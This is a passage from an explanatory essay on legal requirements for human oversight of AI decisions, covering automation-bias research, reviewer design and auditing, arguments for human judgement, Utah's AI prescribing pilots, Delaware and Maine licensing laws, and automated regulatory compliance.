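Professionals may react differently. In a 2022 study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from AI. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Recording an answer first did not make the task take longer. Judging first seems to make people more independent, but not necessarily more accurate.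 If the law requires a person's own conclusion, as *Morgan* does, independence has value in itself. A hospital that wants fewer missed diagnoses should test whether judging first reduces them.

### Required reasons and deliberate friction

Some evidence suggests that people check more carefully when they expect to answer for the result. In an experiment published in 2000 by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, volunteers held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation bias errors than those who were not accountable. Requiring people to fill in a box marked "reasons" may not have the same effect, especially if AI can fill it in and nobody reads it.

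Asking people questions about the AI's work has had mixed results. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people five writing tasks. Each came with an AI-generated plan and draft, and three of the five contained deliberate errors. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to say what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

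People who examined the assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those who answered the "what if" questions accepted the most. The researchers conclude that examining assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively, but it did not do significantly better than no exercise. In a further analysis that allowed for differences between participants and tasks, people who examined assumptions were less accurate than those who did neither exercise. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, so their opinions were a poor guide to what worked. The study gives a regulator little reason to make such exercises compulsory.

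Xu and colleagues propose a more ambitious kind of friction, in which several AI systems give the user conflicting advice and the user has to decide between them. One system's output might recommend refusing the disability claim, while another's might include the objection that the claimant can manage the distance only once a week. The researchers expect moderate disagreement to help, but too much to overwhelm people, who would then give up and accept an answer. They would not use this method where a delay could be fatal. The proposal is plausible but untested. One drawback is that a system that finds the best objection for the officer has done some of the thinking that the law may require of the officer.

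### Second readers, workload caps and rotation

If two reviewers each catch 80% of errors and work independently, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Breast screening offers some support for this. A 2008 review by Paul Taylor and Henry Potts found that adding a second radiologist, with a procedure for settling disagreements, slightly increased the number of cancers found and reduced the number of women called back for further tests.

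People who share a task often don't work independently, though. In a 2018 experiment by Dietlind Helene Cymek, people who monitored an automated system in pairs checked it less than people who worked alone, and the pairs detected no more failures. An agency that pays for a second reader should hide the first reader's conclusion, because otherwise the second reader may not provide a separate review.

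A cap on caseloads is simpler. If reading the file and reaching a provisional view takes 30 minutes, an officer can decide 16 claims a day instead of 40, and the agency needs two and a half times as many officers. Without them, claimants would wait longer. The cap would make careful review possible but, as the puzzle experiment suggests, would not ensure it.

Rotation is meant to counter fading attention. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners changed position about every 20 minutes. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, cites a field study in which screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. But in a simulation published in 2020, professional screeners' performance stayed stable for an hour. The right interval probably depends on how demanding the work is.

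Changing the kind of work a benefits officer does may help more. The officer could decide two of the forty claims each day without seeing the AI's drafts. At 30 minutes per claim, this would take 36 minutes a day more than reviewing two drafts. The officer would keep practising the skill that review depends on, and the agency could compare the officer's decisions with the AI's drafts to estimate how often the system is wrong.

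### Designing and auditing oversight

These measures work better as parts of one design than as separate fixes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for such a design, with oversight at three levels. In the benefits agency, the officer would correct individual drafts, a technical team would look for patterns across thousands of them, and a compliance officer would enforce the legal rules. The technical team might notice that the system keeps shortening claimants' statements even if each officer had seen it only once.

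At each level, the framework builds on the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out. It divides epistemic access into three steps. People must have the right information, notice what matters in it and interpret it correctly. Training about automation bias cannot help with the first step if the officer sees only the draft. Gaube and colleagues also provide a template for recording who does what, which they tried on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, they found that two official overseers might each leave the job to the other.

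The framework's test for oversight is whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. Like the AI Act's oversight duties, the framework does not determine whether a decision is legally a person's own.

An auditor also has to find out whether the written arrangements work in practice. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. An auditor using a checklist might check whether there is a stop button and whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias. This is cheap, but an organisation can tick every box while its overseers miss most errors. An empirical test measures whether overseers detect bad outputs and override them correctly while monitoring the system for a set period. It takes expertise and money, and the results may not hold for another workplace or after a software update.

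They suggest starting with a checklist and adding an empirical test if the answers are unclear. For high-volume work, this seems to rely too much on checklists, because the answers may be clear without showing whether anyone is thinking. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists methods such as keeping audit trails and assessing whether operators can intervene. These are worth checking, but they mostly concern what a person could do. Seeding drafts with errors is a fairly cheap way to test what reviewers actually do, since the agency already has the drafts, the officers and the software.

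Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, an organisation can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible. It should therefore decide in advance what catch rate it will accept, how many seeded errors it will use and what it will do if officers fail. An outside auditor should choose the errors, because an organisation that chooses its own has an incentive to pick ones that are easy to catch.

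## Should the law still require human judgement as AI improves?

Planting errors in drafts and hiring outside auditors both cost money, and they catch fewer mistakes as AI systems make fewer. Negligence law adjusts automatically, because it requires less care as the risk falls. But a statute that requires a person to decide stays the same until a legislature changes it. Whether the legislature should change it depends on why the statute requires a person, because better AI weakens some reasons much more than others.

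### Five reasons for requiring a person

AI progress weakens the *accuracy* argument for requiring human judgement more than it weakens the others. A reviewer corrects some wrong drafts but also introduces errors into some correct ones. Suppose a benefits officer reviews AI drafts, correcting 80% of the wrong ones and wrongly changing 0.5% of the correct ones. If 5% of drafts are wrong, 10,000 drafts contain 500 errors, and the officer's review cuts them to about 148. If only 0.2% are wrong, the officer corrects 16 of the 20 errors but introduces about 50 new ones, leaving about 54. On these assumptions, the officer's review makes the agency less accurate once fewer than about one draft in 160 is wrong.

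*Attention to the individual case* means that a decision should reflect this claimant, not claimants in general. The lack of such attention was a strong objection to systems that scored people on a few facts. The objection is weaker against a system that can process a whole file, because it may take more of the claimant's statement into account than an officer who has twelve minutes for the case. The file may still lack something important, but an AI system could also phone the claimant to ask.

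*Answerability* means that the claimant has someone to argue with and the state has someone to punish. An AI system can answer questions about a refusal, but however accurate it becomes, it has no licence, salary or liberty to lose. However, the law can hold an official or a company responsible without requiring anyone to consider each case, as it does when it makes employers liable for their staff.

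*Democratic authority* is about who may exercise public power. Voters can remove a government whose officials treat claimants badly, but not a software supplier. A legislature can choose to let computers decide, as Australia's did for disability support. It is harder to defend an agency that buys a system and lets the supplier decide what counts as severe pain. This problem may grow as AI improves, because agencies will be able to automate value judgements that older software could not make.

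*Respect for the person judged* is the reason for requiring human judgement that AI progress affects least. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) expected the argument from accuracy to weaken, so they looked for one that would last. They argued that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to judgement themselves. A judge who sentences a thief knows they could one day be tried too, but an AI system could not be, however good its sentences were. This argument supports requiring a human only if that person actually thinks about the case, because an officer who signs a refusal without reading it shows the claimant no more respect than a machine would.

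### Is there a right to a human decision?

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) examined several grounds for a right to have a human decide, including accuracy, the affected person's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, and effects on other people. He concluded that none of them justifies a general right. He would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. Someone treated unfairly by a biased system would be entitled to a better system rather than a human decision.

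This argument is persuasive for predictions that people can later check. If a system estimates that defendants like this one have a 10% chance of missing their court date, a court can find out whether about 10% of them did. The argument is less persuasive when there is no agreed outcome to compare the estimate with, as in deciding how much pain should keep someone from working.

Huq's view also doesn't fully answer the argument from respect, since a person can accept that a machine is accurate and still want another person to hear them. A right to a human hearing on request would address much of that concern. It would cost far less than human review of every case, and people who prefer a quick automated answer could still get one. It would work only if people knew they could ask for a hearing and the person who heard them had the power to change the decision.

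### One reviewer, many jobs

Laws often require a human without explaining what the human is for. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, identified nine roles that lawmakers may have in mind:

- correcting errors and bias, or adapting a decision to unusual circumstances
- taking over or stopping the system in an emergency
- giving reasons that make a decision legitimate
- protecting the dignity of the people affected
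- accepting liability or blame
- standing in for other people or for human values
- slowing the process down
- preserving human jobs
- helping people deal with the system.

Better AI mainly reduces the need for people to correct its mistakes. It does little to reduce the need for someone to accept liability, and it may increase the need for someone to slow things down.

One person often cannot fill several of these roles at once. For example, someone with a name and a licence can accept blame, but cannot catch errors without time, skill and access to the file. Crootof, Kaminski and Price criticise lawmakers for assuming that pairing a human with a machine will combine the strengths of both. They want lawmakers to state which role the human has and to design the rest of the system so that a person can perform that role.

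This would change how the benefits agency uses its officer. If the officer is there to correct errors, the agency should test whether the officer's changes make decisions more accurate, and could drop the review if they don't. If the officer is there to protect claimants' dignity, it would probably be better for the officer to spend the twelve minutes on the phone with the woman with the spinal condition than checking a draft about her.

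### Green's case against relying on oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 such policies. It argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight required, so the policies fail to protect the public. Yet the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the human who has the final word. They also shift responsibility from the officials and companies that chose the system to the staff who use it.

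He proposed that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show that it is suitable for the decision at all and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

The main reply is that imperfect review still catches errors. The programmers who reviewed AI-written code missed most of the hidden bugs, but they found and fixed 39% of them. A reviewer with the authority to change the result can also give the person affected a way to challenge it.

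Whether this reply succeeds depends on what the agency would have done without the reviewer. Suppose officers working without AI get 4% of claims wrong. A new system gets 10% wrong, and officers who review its drafts catch 39% of the errors, so 6.1% of the final decisions are wrong. Review prevents 39 errors per 1,000 claims. But if the agency adopted the system only because it could promise human review, claimants are worse off than before.

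An agency should not treat human review as a reason to adopt an AI system unless it has measured what errors reviewers catch. If it has another good reason to use the system, even weak review may be worth keeping, provided it corrects more decisions than it makes wrong. People can have a way to challenge decisions without a reviewer checking every one, because an appeals officer can hear only the disputed cases.

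Green's proposal would also work fairly well as AI improves. A better system would meet his test of suitability more easily, and an agency that wanted to remove its reviewers could present evidence that they no longer help. The proposal's weakness is that a public review before adoption cannot show what the system will do to a particular claimant two years later.

### Withdrawing review in stages

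Utah is testing whether human review can end gradually. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax a state rule for one company if the agency that regulates the field agrees. On 5 October 2026 the startup Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Patients upload photographs of their face and give their medical history, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The system can prescribe only creams and other topical treatments, and it must block or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne.

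Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the stages are based on patient numbers, but according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, progress through them also depends on results. The page defines a "hard stop" as a condition, such as pregnancy, that must prevent the system from prescribing.

| Stage | Reported plan for Nolla | State's description of the safeguards |
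|---|---|---|
| Before sending | A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients | Two independent Utah doctors approve every prescription |
| After sending | Doctors review prescriptions up to the 500th patient | Doctors review weekly, but only after at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops across hundreds of cases |
| Sampling | Doctors check a weekly sample | Doctors check at least 10% each month, plus every reported harm or disagreement |

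The state's version is safer, because checking a fixed number of patients is weak evidence of safety by itself. If doctors found no dangerous prescription among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 patients, it could still be as high as 0.6%. A 0.6% rate may be acceptable for acne cream, but it would be alarming for a drug that can stop the heart.

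An earlier Utah pilot had a more serious version of this problem. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications, with doctors reviewing each renewal at first. Under the original agreement, the company could qualify for lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, or barely more than one per medication on average. The state now requires 250 within each group of medications before that group can move to lighter review.

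Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case, and at least one of them accepted the renewal 97% of the time. According to slides from the State of Utah, doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with one another.

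These figures are encouraging but could be misleading. They came from doctors who worked for Doctronic, and the state has begun an independent review. More importantly, if the doctors saw the AI's recommendation first, careless doctors would approve it without checking, producing a high agreement rate that would end human review sooner. As at the benefits agency, having doctors decide a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answer would give better evidence.

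### The medical board's objection

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the system was running. The board wrote that each refill requires "reassessment and clinical decision-making", for example to adjust the dose or notice a new drug interaction. Patients who keep getting refills without reassessment might spend years on a treatment that no longer suits them.

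The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), mainly because a doctor was still approving every renewal. This addressed the concern about patients in April, but not about what would happen once doctors stopped doing so. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) raised the same objection, warning that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous".

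The state's better argument is that at every renewal the AI has to ask about side effects, allergies, interactions and whether the drug still works. If the board's concern is that patients must be reassessed, a reliable AI system could do that, and might do it more consistently than a busy clinic. No test result would be enough if the board insists that a doctor do it. In its letter, the board mostly argues that reassessment is needed for safety, so the evidence from the pilot should matter to it.

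Sampling can reveal that a system is making mistakes, but it can leave most of the affected patients unprotected. Suppose the acne system issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 1% of them are wrong. Doctors who check 100 at random have about a 35% chance of finding no wrong prescriptions. Over several months they would still discover the problem and could fix it for later patients. But nine in ten of the patients who had already received a wrong prescription would not have had it checked, and would have to notice the mistake themselves. They can ask for a free consultation with a human doctor at any time, which preserves some of the attention and respect that routine review was meant to provide.

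### A doctor's name on an unseen prescription

*Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) quotes Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, who described the renewal pilot as "giving something that is not human a medical license". The state rejects this description. Every prescription goes out under a human doctor's licence, patients can still sue for malpractice, and companies must carry insurance that covers the AI or set aside money for claims.

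By the sampling stage, though, that doctor won't have seen most of the prescriptions. The Utah office says a doctor may approve a renewal "through the protocol" that doctors set for the system. This is reasonable if the named doctor really chose the protocol, can see how it performs and can suspend it. A doctor who was paid only for the use of their licence would be in a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they did not control. The insurance requirement helps ensure that patients can be compensated, but it does not protect the doctor's licence.

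Utah is extending the approach with three new pilots that could eventually let AI provide care plans and medication without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). Each pilot may initially run for at most twelve months, so the state must decide again before it continues. This is a useful safeguard because a permanent law would tend to stay in force even if the results were bad.

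### Reserving the role for humans

Delaware has ruled out AI doctors and nurses, however well they perform on tests. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 191* (2026), which became law in April, bars any "nonhuman entity", including an AI agent, from holding a licence as a nurse or physician assistant or a certificate to practise medicine. It also bars them from using titles such as "doctor" or "nurse". Oregon has a similar law on titles, according to the American College of Radiology.

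According to Cape Gazette's *Healthcare AI bill passes unanimously in the House* (2026), the sponsor, Cindy Romer, said that the bill does not ban AI in healthcare but ensures that patients know who is treating them and who is accountable. The bill does this fairly well, because a patient who deals with a "doctor" in Delaware can be confident that this is a person who could lose their licence.

But the law puts no limit on how licensed humans use AI, so it ensures that a human is answerable without requiring them to exercise any judgement. A Delaware doctor could sign an AI system's diagnoses without reading them and still comply with it, though this might break other rules on medical practice. Utah's arrangement might also comply, since a licensed human remains the prescriber.

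Maine reserves the work as well as the title. Silverboard and colleagues describe a 2026 law that lets mental health professionals use AI for administration and limited supplementary purposes, but not to make treatment decisions or communicate therapeutically with patients. This protects human judgement much more strongly, but has greater drawbacks if AI becomes good at therapy. The ban would be easiest to defend if patients value being understood by another person. If the legislature was worried that current systems make dangerous mistakes, the ban should have an expiry date so that legislators have to review the evidence again.

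### Letting AI do the compliance work

Some legally required tasks consist mainly of gathering information and writing it up. O’Keefe and Frazier (2026) predict in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* that AI will do many of these tasks cheaply. They focus on the duties of companies that develop AI. AI systems could run safety evaluations of other systems, search them for weaknesses, monitor for incidents and report them to regulators. They could also follow changes in the law, write transparency reports and train staff.

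O'Keefe and Frazier use this prediction to address a disagreement about when to regulate. Regulating early may impose costs that small companies cannot afford, while waiting may leave the public unprotected. They propose *automatability triggers*, which would bring a new regulation into force only once AI could do most of the work of complying with it at an acceptable price. Utah's stages, by contrast, remove a human duty once AI has proved good enough.

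Their example is a law against exporting, without permission, AI models that make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. It would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test existed which

- could determine whether the law covered a model
- was wrong about no more than 1% of covered models and 1% of other models
- was available to every company on fair terms, for no more than $10,000 per model
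- produced a clear summary for further human review.

The numbers are only illustrative, but the accuracy condition would be hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a test misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, an evaluator would have to try it on about 300 dangerous models without a single miss. The evaluator would also have to know independently that those models were dangerous, which currently takes the slow human evaluation that the test is supposed to replace.

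O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, concede that an administration opposed to regulation could delay the finding, and that a dangerous capability might arrive before the tool for detecting it. For risks as grave as an engineered pandemic, the second possibility seems a strong reason to set a fallback date on which the law takes effect even without the finding.

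They also suggest that using an approved tool properly could count as evidence that a company had complied. In a weaker version, a regulator could still prove that it had not. In a stronger version, use of the tool would be conclusive evidence of reasonable care and block negligence claims. The stronger version would be a mistake if it protected a company whose staff had noticed a danger that the tool missed, because staff would then have less reason to look for dangers themselves.

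### Tasks that AI compliance leaves out

O'Keefe and Frazier exclude several kinds of work from their prediction. AI agents that work only on computers cannot guard a data centre. They cannot do *red-teaming* (trying to make a system misbehave) where a rule requires humans to do it. They also cannot shorten a fixed waiting period, such as six months before a company may release a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work). O'Keefe and Frazier also think many government tasks should remain exclusively human.

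In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Ohm (2025) is more optimistic about costs and expects most compliance to become almost free. But he accepts that AI cannot fully automate rules that require humans to work with one another, such as scrutiny by a board, review by an oversight committee or consultation with the public. A duty to decide personally belongs in this group. An AI system can prepare everything the officer needs, but the officer must reach the conclusion to perform the duty.

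California's privacy rules require work that AI could do, but they also require a named human. A business that uses automated technology for significant decisions must assess whether the risks to people's privacy outweigh the benefits. The law firm Wilson Elser says the written report must cover, among other things, the system's logic and limitations and the people who contributed to, reviewed and approved the assessment. For assessments from 2026 and 2027, the business must send the regulator a summary and an attestation by 1 April 2028, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Risk Assessments Under the CCPA* (2026).

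The person who attests must give their name and title, know enough about the assessment to provide accurate information, and declare under penalty of perjury that the information is "true and correct". Baker McKenzie's *Now It's Personal* points out that few people in a company are likely to qualify, because executive teams usually have a dozen members or fewer.

An AI system could still draft the whole assessment, but the executive has a personal reason to find out whether it is right, which using an approved tool would not give them. California's perjury law strengthens that reason by treating an unqualified statement that someone does not know to be true like one they know to be false. However, an executive who honestly believed the AI's draft would probably have a defence.

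The attestation covers only the truth of the information. The executive does not have to swear that they personally weighed the risks against the benefits and agree with the result, so they could verify every fact in the submission and leave that judgement entirely to the AI. Similarly, a lawyer can verify every citation in a brief without considering whether the argument is sound.

### Can AI judge safety work?

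A safety evaluation can produce a number, such as how often a model helps with a dangerous request. Someone still has to judge whether that was the right thing to measure and whether the result is reassuring. To test whether an AI system could make such judgements, a regulator might show it 100 pairs of safety plans, ask which plan in each pair was better, and check how often it agreed with experts, compared with the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

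If the system matched the experts on 60 pairs, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 70%, so the system might have done little better than guessing. A larger test would measure agreement more precisely, but agreement is not the same as good judgement. If the experts often disagreed with one another, a system that disagreed with their choice would not necessarily be wrong.

Most of the tasks on O'Keefe and Frazier's list are easier to check than this; an incident report, for example, is either complete or incomplete. Automation is harder to justify where experts disagree, because a regulator would have no reliable answers to compare with the AI's and so couldn't show that it had become good enough.

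For now, a developer could reasonably let AI run its evaluations, collect the results and draft the report to the regulator. People should still choose which dangers to test for and decide whether the results justify releasing the model. A trigger based on the price and error rate of a testing tool would not show when AI was ready to make those choices.
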